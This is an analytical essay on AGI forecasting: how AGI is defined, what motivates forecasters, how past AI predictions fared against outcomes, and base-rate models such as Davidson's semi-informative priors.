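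Hassabis had rejected this kind of claim in January, before Astra existed. He said AGI shouldn't become a marketing term and defined it as a system with all human cognitive abilities, including the ability to invent a new theory of physics or a new kind of art. By that standard, Astra would have to do far more than solve problems people have already posed. The ARC Prize Foundation also says it isn't claiming Astra is AGI, whatever its score.

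Brockman's claim is easiest to defend under the looser academic definitions. A system that does olympiad mathematics, writes software, books a tennis court and explains itself in ordinary conversation is general in a sense that no machine was in 2020. Someone who defines AGI that way can reasonably say it has arrived, but that claim doesn't support predictions of mass unemployment or rapid scientific progress, which rely on the stricter definitions.

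Hassabis has proposed training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. The test would be hard to run fairly. Text from before 1911 is only a small fraction of what current models learn from, so a failure might reflect a lack of data rather than a lack of ability. Any later document that slipped into the training set could also reveal the answer. But success would be very difficult for Marcus to dismiss, and it would give Brockman much better evidence than a feeling.

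### Money, reputation and inside knowledge

Company leaders benefit when people believe that AGI is close, because the belief attracts investors, customers and staff. They can have other motives too. According to Tom's Guide, Hassabis has acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously. A date chosen partly for its effect on the audience, even for a good cause, is a less reliable guide to what the speaker expects.

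The blog Tech Trenches sees a financial motive behind the Astra announcement. OpenAI shares revenue with Microsoft, and under their old agreement the payments would have stopped when OpenAI reached AGI. On 27 April 2026 the companies agreed that payments would run through 2030 whatever happens to the technology. Tech Trenches finds it suspicious that the "AGI era" began 129 days later. However, the change removed OpenAI's most direct financial reason for declaring AGI, so in this respect the timing counts in Brockman's favour. It also left Microsoft with less reason to challenge such a declaration, which probably made it easier to declare AGI casually.

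The critics have interests as well, though this doesn't make their arguments wrong. LeCun has founded a company to develop world models, and it will be easier to fund if investors think LLMs are a dead end. Chollet also has his own research company. Marcus asks readers to subscribe at the end of the post in which he rules out AGI this decade, and he has criticised deep learning for so long that changing his mind would badly damage his reputation.

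AI company leaders and their staff sometimes speak or act against their own interests, which suggests that they mostly believe what they say about fast progress, although sincere people can still be wrong. In 2025, Amodei moved his forecast to a later date, which can't have helped him raise money. Hassabis said in April 2026 that AI was "a bit overhyped" for the coming year. Lin wants AI companies, including his employer, to cut the pace of research to about a quarter of the current rate. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September, at what it called a "real competitive cost". But actions don't always match words. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasts METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed with Amodei's calls to slow down.

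Company leaders also have an advantage because they use systems months before anyone else. Altman knew in August what Astra could do, while Marcus didn't. This should make leaders better at predicting the next year, but it helps much less with 2030, because nobody has seen the systems that will exist then. It would be sensible to give their views extra weight on what the next model will do, but very little extra weight on when the remaining problems will be solved.

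Leaders also partly control what they are forecasting. If Amodei gets the slowdown he wants, AGI will come later than he would otherwise expect, but the delay wouldn't mean he had misjudged the technology. Leaders usually don't say whether their dates allow for this influence.

### A prediction that nobody can grade

The *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review of the field, includes the prediction "AGI 2027" without defining AGI, so readers could agree on every fact about a system and still disagree about whether the prediction had come true. Suppose that at the end of 2027 the best system is somewhat better than Astra but still needs supervision on long jobs. A reader who shares Brockman's view would say that AGI had already arrived in 2026. One who uses the charter's definition would want evidence about most of the economy and would probably say that AGI had not arrived. One who uses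 Hassabis's January definition would certainly say that it had not. The prediction also has no probability attached, and it is unclear whether it would count as correct if AGI came early.

A version that could be scored would not have to be much longer. For example, "There is a 10% chance that by 31 December 2027 more than half of LEAP's panel will agree that AGI exists" specifies an event, a deadline, a judge and a probability. The 10% is only illustrative, but anyone who published a real number in this form could be scored on it.

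OpenAI came closer to this in 2025, when it set goals of building an AI research intern by September 2026 and a full AI researcher by early 2028, as The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028* reports. Both goals have a date and describe a kind of work. But OpenAI judges its own success, and on 6 September 2026 it announced, based on its own measurements, that it had met the first goal on time. Before 2028, it could ask outside researchers to specify which research projects the finished system must complete and how much human help it may have.

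## How earlier predictions turned out

Many older predictions about AI had deadlines that have passed. The most famous ones, from the 1950s and 1960s, were decades too early. Since 2022 most forecasters have made the opposite mistake and expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. The two mistakes aren't directly comparable, because the early optimists were forecasting human-level AI itself, while most forecasts that can be scored today concern test results, revenue and other things that should come before it.

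### The early optimists

Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, wrote that machines would "be capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". People usually date the line to 1965, when he reprinted it in a book, but Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down the original texts of many early forecasts for Open Philanthropy, dates it to 1960. No such machine existed by 1980 or 1985, the deadlines those dates imply. In a 1957 talk, Simon had also predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took forty years for a computer to beat the reigning champion, when Deep Blue defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997.

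Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, said in 1961 that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within his generation's lifetime. By 1967 he was more confident, and wrote that within a generation "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved". Neither had happened by the time he died in 2016.

The mathematician I. J. Good gave dates more often than either of them.

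| Year of forecast | What Good expected | When |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | A "really useful artificial brain" | About 1972–1989 |
| 1962 | Machines that design better machines and transform science | 1978 |
| 1965 | A machine far better than any person at all intellectual work | Probably before 2001 |
| 1970 | The same | About 1984–2004 |

Good's central estimate of the time until artificial general intelligence was 20 years in 1959 and 24 years in 1970. His 1959 forecast was conditional on someone building it within a century, which he thought more likely than not.

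Part of the optimism came from chess. According to a history that Muehlhauser quotes, the first AI researchers believed that a program that played great chess would capture the core of human intelligence, and that they could then apply the same principles to other problems. They were wrong, because Deep Blue could play chess but do nothing else.

### How many researchers agreed with them

Muehlhauser thinks that AI hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that people exaggerate it by repeating a few quotations. Simon, for example, goes on from his famous line to say that people will keep an advantage in rough manual work, some kinds of problem solving and jobs that depend on meeting others face to face, so he was not predicting the end of human labour.

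In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as predicting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. The quotation is widely repeated but may be false. Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. His denial is easy to believe because the article also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and described a robot that could barely get down a straight corridor as nearly ready to explore the Moon.

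Other scientists were unconvinced at the time. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came. When Minsky offered at a 1961 panel to bet that an existing IBM computer could read print faster than a person if someone programmed it properly, John Pierce, the head of research at Bell Labs, asked how long he would have to wait. Most early papers on AI gave no forecast, and Muehlhauser suggests that doubters had less reason than enthusiasts to publish one.

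The survey that Michie reported in 1973 gives a better idea of opinion in the field. Of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected adult human-level machines within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% in more than 50. The first group has been wrong since 1992 and the second since 2022, at least by the stricter definitions of AGI. But the largest group has not been proved wrong, although they answered close to the height of the excitement about AI.

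In the 1960s, a few famous researchers promised AGI in twenty years. For a generation after about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as something they might see soon. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about "expert systems", programs that copied a specialist's decisions in one narrow area. It is therefore misleading to say that researchers have been promising AGI in twenty years for the past seventy.

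### Is AGI always twenty years away?

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) drew on 257 predictions about AI that two researchers at the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with advanced AI, had found by searching the literature since 1950. Of these, 95 gave some kind of date for human-level AI. People with relevant expertise made 62 of the dated predictions, and journalists, writers and other non-experts made the other 33.

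Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year. He used the midpoint if someone gave a range, or the year to which they assigned a 50% chance. When a prediction was about AI slightly below or above human level, he left its date unchanged because he thought the collection had about as many of one as of the other. This makes the dates comparable but hides how unsure people were.

The experts' predictions were often fifty years apart. Their most common prediction was 16 to 25 years ahead, given by 21 of the 62 experts (34%) and 13 of the 33 non-experts (39%). Armstrong and Sotala found no visible difference between the two groups' predictions. They suspected that both groups chose their dates in much the same way, since nobody gets feedback on a forecast of AGI.

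They also tested the theory that people predict AGI will arrive just in time to save them from death. For 55 predictions, they could estimate how long the predictor would live. Only 12 of the predicted dates (22%) fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. If the gaps between the two dates had been spread evenly over the 60 years that their graph covers, about 17% would have fallen that close by chance, so the theory has almost no support.

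Armstrong and Sotala's last comparison is weaker than they make it sound. The 15 predictions that had already failed looked much like the full set of 95. From this, Armstrong and Sotala conclude that recent predictions may share the same faults. But the 95 include those 15, so the groups overlap. A prediction also had to be fairly short-range to have failed by 2012. For example, a 1970 prediction that AGI was a century away could not have failed by then.

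Muehlhauser also objects that 46 of the 65 predictions by individuals in a later version of the collection came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit set of futurists from the 1990s, and people whom one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Only three of the 65 were made between 1971 and 1992. The people who built the collection moved in the same circles as the futurists, so the cluster at twenty years may reflect what those circles believed more than what AI researchers did.

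Recent surveys also don't fit the joke that AGI is always the same number of years away. AI Impacts' respondents put high-level machine intelligence 45 years away in 2016 and 18 years away in 2024. Armstrong and Sotala's advice to allow for much more uncertainty in any AGI date still seems right, for late dates as much as for early ones.

Some individual thinkers fared better. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examined five well-known cases, including the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's 1965 attack on AI. Muehlhauser judged that attack largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. But Dreyfus was criticising the methods of his day, and his criticism didn't show how long it would take to find better ones.

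### The tests that AI passed early

The Forecasting Research Institute has scored the first 38 of the 172 questions in its 2022 tournament. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group assigned to what happened in AI. The MATH benchmark is a set of competition math problems, MMLU covers school and university subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long passages.

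| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Specialists' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Language models improved faster than expected, and this raised all four scores, so the four surprises were not independent. If they had been, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen. The table is good evidence of one large mistake, but not of a general inability to forecast.

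The same people expected green hydrogen and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to advance much faster than they did, so they were not cautious about technology in general. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups did no better than a simple rule that extended the existing trend.

*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) found a similar split within AI, with Metaculus users underestimating benchmark scores but overestimating growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. NATO's 2020 worry that AI might plateau was thus an extreme case of a common error, underestimating what AI would be able to do.

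Forecasters kept underestimating AI progress after ChatGPT. In 2025 and 2026, LEAP and its members forecast several measures for the end of 2026, and AI has already reached or nearly reached most of the values they predicted.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard programming problems | Median expert: 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
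| Time horizon at 80% success | Median expert: 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The FrontierMath and revenue rows come from Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025. He expected faster progress on FrontierMath than most of the panel did, but the date he forecast was still more than three years too late.

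The programming result looks worst for the experts, because AI reached their 2030 figure within weeks. But the test had only 15 problems, according to a comment under Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, so the winning model, GPT-5.2, scored 33% by solving five. The previous four leaders had solved one each, covering three different problems in total, and only two of GPT-5.2's five were problems no model had solved before. Todd gives a higher score of 53% by the end of 2025, possibly because the problems change over time.

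LEAP's longer-range forecast for the time horizon also looks too slow. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in spring 2026, the median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks with an 80% success rate by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037. Going from 3.1 hours to eight takes about 1.4 doublings, so the horizon would reach eight hours in October 2026 if it doubles every four months, or in February 2027 if it doubles every seven.

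Todd attributes his underestimates of AI progress to two mistakes. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how scores rise when AI progresses steadily. A score that doubles from 2% to 4% may later double from 10% to 20% rather than rise only to 12%, so a low score can make progress seem stalled shortly before it rises quickly.

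### Forecasters who were about right

Some forecasters did not underestimate AI progress. In late 2024 and early 2025, AI Digest asked 421 people to forecast AI progress in 2025. Most were junior AI professionals, and half of the respondents expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median answers with the results.

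| Benchmark | Median forecast for 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing real software faults | 88% | 80.9% |

The forecasters were close on two tests, underestimated progress on two and slightly overestimated it on one. They did much better than the superforecasters in 2022, but had to look only a year ahead and already knew about the faster trend.

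The researchers in AI Impacts' 2016 survey also did fairly well. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked their forecasts for 32 tasks and found that the overly optimistic and overly pessimistic ones roughly balanced. They expected AI to write simple sorting programs in Python in 2026, but it did so in 2021. They also expected a robot to fold laundry as well as the best humans by about 2021, but none had by then. AI generally mastered tasks involving text or code earlier than forecast and physical tasks later, a division that LeCun and Hassabis now argue about.

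### Problems nobody had solved

The largest apparent miss was in mathematics. According to Todd, AI Impacts' respondents in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem. In 2025, LEAP's median expert gave a 60% chance by 2040, counting cases where AI only helped. Todd himself gave a 7% chance by December 2027.

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium problem about the equations of fluid flow. Mathematicians have not yet validated the proof, and Todd says this could take several years. Until they do, the 2054 forecast is very doubtful but not refuted. OpenAI claimed hundreds of further results in October, but it accepts that those without computer-checked proofs could contain errors.

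Ajeya Cotra reports in *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) that by August AI agents had settled more than a dozen open mathematical questions with proofs or counterexamples verified by formal proof checkers. Several systems also got a perfect score at that summer's International Mathematical Olympiad. Most of the open questions were obscure and far easier than a Millennium problem, but two years earlier few forecasters expected AI to achieve even this much.

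Cotra graded ten predictions she had made in January about what AI would do in 2026. AI had progressed much faster in mathematics than she predicted. It had also finished a Pokémon game, which she had thought 80% likely by the end of the year. Its progress in making short films roughly matched her prediction. She could find no clear case of an AI organising a child's birthday party from start to finish, and AI was still far from being able to plan a wedding for 100 guests. Overall, she judged that AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted.

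### Forecasts that were too fast

Predictions about self-driving cars are the best-known recent failure. Elon Musk told investors in April 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020, and it had none. The cars could already drive themselves much of the time, but making them safe enough to drive without anyone watching took far longer. Karpathy now expects a similar delay with AI agents.

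Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026) lists 29 failed predictions by 29 people. Twelve of the predictions date from 2016 to 2025 and are mostly about cars, jobs, agents and AGI. The subtitle, "12 of 29 named forecasters", wrongly suggests that the other 17 were right. Because the page includes only failures, it can show what kinds of forecast go wrong but not how often.

*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, also predicted faster progress than occurred. The group's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that the scenario's measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, an event the scenario placed in April 2027 would happen around May 2028. The group had particularly overestimated how much AI was speeding up programmers in early 2025. It explains that METR had not yet published the study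 in which AI slowed programmers down.

The group assessed its own scenario, *AI 2027*, and found that it had predicted faster progress than occurred. The assessment is more believable because it went against the group's own forecast. By the middle of 2026, progress had risen to between 70% and 90% of the predicted pace, according to Todd. Revenue was higher than predicted. The scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, and Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. Although its timeline was somewhat too fast, *AI 2027* was still one of the more accurate forecasts of the period.

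Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, had done even better with an earlier forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes his 2021 post "What 2026 Looks Like" as almost entirely right. Two of the mistakes it lists were events he expected later than they happened: American limits on chip exports to China, and AI beating people at the board game Diplomacy. This is impressive, but many people wrote about the future of AI in 2021, and readers remember his post because it came true.

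Todd found company leaders a little too optimistic. He suggests that if they said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to 18 months. In January 2025, Amodei forecast that AI would beat almost all humans at almost all tasks in two to three years. By Todd's rule, that would happen between 2027 and 2034. This range is too wide to help much with planning, and nobody knows whether a rule based on short-term predictions works for longer ones.

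The most aggressive AGI forecasts are only now nearing their predicted dates. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* puts the probability of that at about 6%. *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, predicted AGI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades eight of the essay's major predictions and finds three on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to judge. The wrong prediction was that freely available models would fade away.

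### Jobs, growth and public concern

Forecasters predicted AI's effects on the wider economy more accurately. Todd says most of them expected AI to have no large effect on economic growth or employment by now, and it hasn't had one. They expected workers to use AI for about 4% of their tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%.

Revenue was the exception, and AI Digest's forecasters underestimated it. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined revenue of $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, and the companies reached $30.4 billion. An out-of-date starting figure explains some of the gap, but the growth rates many forecasters used would have given at most about $19 billion even from the right figure. The forecasters overestimated public concern about technology, expecting 2% of Americans to name it as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

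AI companies' income can grow fivefold in a year without showing up in national statistics, because an income of $30 billion is only around a thousandth of the American economy. The forecasters who expected rapid progress on benchmarks and a normal economy were right about both, so the two results are compatible.

### From a benchmark to a date for AGI

Forecasters underestimated how quickly AI would improve on benchmarks, but this does not necessarily mean that their AGI dates are too late. Suppose a forecaster expected AI to master FrontierMath in 2030 and to reach AGI 15 years later, in 2045, but AI masters it in 2026. If she still thinks that 15 years of work remain, her new date is 2041. If she instead decides that the test required less general ability than she had supposed, and that 19 years remain, her date is still 2045.

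Both responses can be reasonable. The chess researchers of the 1960s would have done well to choose the second. But someone who always chooses it, dismissing each test as too easy once AI has passed it, will never learn anything from progress.

Forecasters who agree about benchmarks can disagree about AGI by decades. Epoch AI cites Eli Lifland, whose median was around 2031, and Ege Erdil, co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who expects AGI to take several decades. They differ mainly over how much benchmarks reveal about how far away AGI is. Among AI Digest's 421 forecasters, those who expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) after 2030 scored slightly better on the 2025 questions than those who expected it sooner. The difference was small enough to be due to chance, so the scores did little to settle which group was right about HLMI.

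AI reached Cotra's smaller milestones earlier than she predicted, but she doesn't think she should automatically raise her probabilities for the most extreme outcomes as a result. She chose those milestones partly because they were easy to specify, and tasks that are easy to specify tend to suit AI.

Evidence about the link would be more useful than another benchmark. Todd had expected AI to be much better at solving hard problems with known solutions than at having new ideas, but in mathematics the gap turned out to be narrow, which supports early dates for AGI. The lack of an AI that can plan weddings is evidence against early dates, since AI companies would profit from selling one and the job requires no rare talent. Both results fit the pattern that AI does best where a computer can check the answer.

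Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* found that most older forecasts of ten years or more were too vague to judge and that few came with probabilities. The 2022 tournament avoided both problems, and its question about whether Nick Bostrom will affirm that AGI exists can be scored in 2030. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the specialists 9%. If he doesn't, both groups will get nearly perfect Brier scores, 0.0001 and 0.0081, and the result will barely distinguish them. If he does, both will score very badly, with 0.98 for the superforecasters and 0.83 for the specialists.

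## What base rates suggest

Researchers have been trying to build AGI since 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched the field. By the stricter definitions, they had still not succeeded in 2026. Forecasters can use those two facts to estimate the chance of success in the next twenty years, without relying on benchmarks, surveys or opinions about language models. But the estimate depends heavily on one other number, and history gives only a rough idea of what it should be.

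### A formula for repeated failure

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all anyone knows is that it has risen every day so far. His "rule of succession" treats each day as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. In a study for Open Philanthropy, *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) applied the rule to AGI and then generalised it. In the simplest version, each calendar year of research is a trial.

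Imagine that before 1956 someone had already seen one success and *b* failures. The chance that the first real year succeeds is the share of successes, 1/(1+*b*). Each failed year adds one more failure, so after *n* failed years the chance that the next year also fails is (*b*+*n*)/(*b*+*n*+1). The chance of failing *m* more years in a row is

(*b*+*n*)/(*b*+*n*+1) × (*b*+*n*+1)/(*b*+*n*+2) × … × (*b*+*n*+*m*−1)/(*b*+*n*+*m*)

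Each denominator except the last cancels the numerator after it, which leaves (*b*+*n*)/(*b*+*n*+*m*). Subtracting this from 1 gives

chance of AGI within *m* years = *m*/(*b*+*n*+*m*)

In Laplace's rule, *b* is 1. With 64 failed years by 2020, the rule gave a chance of 20/85, or about 24%, that AGI would arrive by 2040. With 70 failed years by 2026, it gives a chance of 20/91, or about 22%, that AGI will arrive by 2046.

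The problem with *b* = 1 is that it gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of research and a 91% chance of arriving within ten. Davidson points out that ambitious research projects almost never succeed that quickly, and that the ten-year figure also depends on the length of a trial, rising to 99% if each month counts as one. Trial length hardly affects today's figure, since 840 failed months still give a 22% chance of AGI in the next 240. But a more sensible first-year chance leads to a much lower figure today.

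Under this model, someone in 1956 would have given AGI an even chance of arriving within *b* years. Davidson's preferred first-year chance is 1/300, so *b* is 299. The chance of AGI by 2046 is then 20/389, or about 5%.

| First-year chance | Years until an even chance, as seen in 1956 | Chance in the first 20 years, as seen in 1956 | Chance by 2046, as seen in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 | 95% | 22% |
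| 1/50 | 49 | 29% | 14% |
| 1/100 | 99 | 17% | 11% |
| 1/300 | 299 | 6.3% | 5.1% |
| 1/1000 | 999 | 2.0% | 1.8% |

Seventy years of failure to build AGI should change an extreme optimist's mind completely but barely affect someone who always expected it to be very hard. So a forecaster who gives AGI a 1% chance in the next twenty years must believe that it was always likely to take many centuries, because the past failures alone don't justify a probability that low.

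This weakens NATO's suggestion in 2020 that AGI might be "chimeric". Reding and Eaton's only argument for it was that more than 60 years had passed without success. Davidson calculates how much such a record should change the belief that AGI is impossible. Someone who began with a 20% chance that AGI was impossible, and a 1/300 chance of success in the first year if it was possible, should have raised the 20% only to 23% by 2020. With a first-year chance of 1/10, they should have raised it to 67%, because they would have expected success much sooner.

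NATO's other claim, that AGI was "unlikely" within twenty years, fits the formula well. From 2020, the formula gives a 24% chance with Laplace's starting point and a 5% chance with Davidson's, and either could be called unlikely.

The starting year matters less than the first-year chance. Davidson also considers counting from 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to the brain's became affordable, on the grounds that earlier failures are weak evidence. With a first-year chance of 1/300, starting in 2000 raises the chance of AGI by 2046 only from 5.1% to 5.8%.

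### What AGI resembles

Davidson defined AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money. He asked what someone should believe if they had gone into isolation in 1956 and had since heard only how much effort was going into AI research and that AGI had not arrived. He used four reference classes to estimate the first-year chance. The last column of the table applies the formula above to his figures.

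| Reference class | First-year chance | Chance by 2046 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that an established research field is trying to build | 1/3000 at the lowest, 1/300 cautiously, 1/50 optimistically | 0.6%, 5% or 14% |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Below 9% |
| Transformative technologies that researchers were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100 | Below 11% |
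| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | 8% |

Davidson gives the most weight to ambitious technologies. He lists 11 major scientific and technical achievements, which took a median of 75 years. But a list of achievements leaves out failed projects, and his cautious estimate of 1/300 is partly meant to allow for them.

Transformative technologies have been rare, and AGI can't be more likely to arrive in a given year than a transformative technology of any kind. Davidson assumed that history contained two comparable events, which is very little to base a rate on. The best data is on mathematical conjectures, from an AI Impacts study of how long they took to resolve, but proving a theorem has the least in common with building AGI.

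One check on the method is to apply it to other technologies that researchers were already trying to build. A comment on the forum post *Report on Semi-informative priors for AI timelines* argues that the same starting probability should apply to mind reading, fully immersive virtual reality and medicine that extends life faster than people age. If ten such projects each had the 22% chance that Laplace's rule assigns to AGI, about two should succeed within twenty years. If each had a 5% chance, the expected number would be one half. Davidson expected fewer than one such success in two decades, so he capped the first-year chance at 1/100.

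He chose a range of 1/1000 to 1/100 by judgement, not by a formula. He calls all four arguments "fairly weak" and says others could reasonably choose numbers three times higher or lower.

### Counting by researchers or computation

Calendar years are a crude measure of effort, because AI research used far more people and computing power in 2020 than in 1960. Davidson therefore used two other definitions of a trial. One is a 1% increase in the total years of work AI researchers have done. The other is a 1% increase in the largest amount of computation anyone has used to develop an AI system.

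Counting by computation raises the near-term figure because computation has grown so quickly. Davidson assumed that total research effort in a typical field grows by 4.3% a year, doubling about every 16.5 years. He also assumed that five doublings of computation were worth one doubling of research effort, based on an OpenAI study of how fast image-recognition algorithms had improved. A tenfold increase in computation is about 3.3 doublings, so it counts as roughly 11 "ordinary years" of research.

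Between 1956 and 2020, the price of computation fell by a factor of 10^11, and in Davidson's model spending on the largest system rose from $1 to $4.6 million. He counts these two changes together as about 193 ordinary years. He expected prices to fall another hundredfold by 2036 and considered two levels of spending.

| How the years to 2036 count | Failed years by 2020 | Years to come | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
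|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 64 | 16 | 4% |
| Computation, if spending reaches $100 million | 193 | 37 | 7% |
| Computation, if spending reaches $100 billion | 193 | 69 | 12% |

These figures use the simple formula with *b* = 299, and Davidson's own calculation gives almost the same results: 4%, 7% and 13%. Counting trials by computation instead of calendar years puts two to four times as many trials in the same sixteen years. It also raises the count of past failures, which lowers the chance, but this has less effect because *b* is so large. The $100 million assumption already looks far too low, since Cotra expected spending to reach about $1 billion by 2025 and was nearly right.

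Davidson's central estimates of the chance of AGI by 2036 were 4% when counting years, 8% when counting research effort and 15% when counting computation. The last is higher than the figure in the table because he also averaged in estimates based on the brain and evolution, similar to Cotra's. He then combined all three ways of counting, assigned an initial 10% chance that AGI is impossible, and gave less weight to any version that had implied AGI was likely by 2020. This produced a central estimate of 8% by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%. If AGI had not arrived by 2025, the central estimate would fall to 4.6%.

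Davidson's central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2100 was only 20%. LEAP's definition of AGI is also demanding, yet its median expert gives an 80% chance that the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Most of the experts' confidence must therefore come from what AI systems can do and how fast they are improving, which Davidson deliberately left out.

The model implausibly makes AGI more likely to arrive in the first year of research than in any later one. Davidson tested versions in which AGI needs several separate breakthroughs, which makes early success very unlikely. He kept the chance of AGI in the first 100 years at about 25%, so some of the probability moved from early years to later ones. The chance by 2036 rose from 4.2% to 5.4% with two breakthroughs and 6.9% with a hundred. These versions assume that nobody knows how many breakthroughs remain. Someone who was sure that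 several were still missing would get a lower figure.

### How often long-range technology forecasts come true

Another base rate is how often forecasts of new technology succeed. If most technologies that experts expect within twenty years do arrive, that is a reason to take their AGI dates seriously. Published success rates for long-range forecasts range from 14% to 89%, and much of the difference comes from how researchers grade the forecasts.

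In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) checked 1990s predictions about military technology in 2020. They took 81 forecasts from five sources, including a magazine article, a book, an Army study and a novel by a US Army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists judged the forecasts, though not every scientist judged every forecast. A forecast was fully correct if the technology existed anywhere in the world as a finished system that had passed its tests (TRL 8), as a product for sale, or in at least experimental use. Judges could also give partial credit.

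The average score was 76%. Counting every statement that was at least half right gives 81%, and requiring more than half gives 73%. The highest figure, 89%, counts any statement that pointed to a promising area of research, even if the technology didn't exist yet.

Forecasts about sensors, cyber warfare and command systems averaged 87%, while those about weapons, protection and vehicles averaged 65%. Forecasts about weapons for targets in direct view did worst, at 50%. That group includes opposite forecasts about lasers and about electromagnetic guns, so some were bound to be wrong.

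Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, found a similar split in a 1967 list of 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener thought "very likely" by 2000. A panel judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely, but about 80% of those on computers and communications were correct. Albright suggests that computing was easier to forecast because its costs were already falling steadily in 1967. This gives some support to forecasts based on METR's measurements, but only for the kind of work METR measures.

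*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) reports the lowest success rate. It counted a forecast as successful only if its timing was off by no more than 30% of the time between the forecast and the predicted date. According to Kott and Perconti's account, about 38% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of those eleven or more years ahead did. Of the nine features tested, only how far ahead the forecast looked and the method used made a significant difference, and quantitative methods did better than qualitative ones.

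A twenty-year forecast can be right about whether a technology will exist but badly wrong about when. Suppose someone predicted in 2000 that a new kind of drone would exist by 2020, and it appeared in 2010. Kott and Perconti would count the forecast as a success because the drone existed by the deadline. Fye and colleagues would count it as a failure because the drone did not appear between 2014 and 2026.

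Kott and Perconti also describe a small study by Parente and Anderson-Parente, which is closer in form to NATO's judgement because half its forecasts were that something would not happen. In 1981 researchers made 18 predictions about mental health care. By 2011, 13 of them (72%) had proved correct, but someone tossing a coin for each prediction would do at least as well about one time in 20.

### What the graders left out

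Researchers can grade only clear forecasts. Kott and Perconti excluded statements that were too vague, sources with no definite date, and technologies they couldn't assess without secret information. They also removed the forecasters' caveats, so "possible if research goes well" became a plain prediction. They might have excluded NATO's sentence about AGI, because it sets no test for "human-level".

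The 76% therefore applies to technologies that someone could describe clearly decades ahead. Many were improvements to things armies already had, such as a precision-guided mortar round. Forecasters can score well on these because they know roughly what has to be built, which isn't true of AGI. A better test would compare the forecasts with those of a simple rule, such as predicting that every weapon already in development would be ready by 2020.

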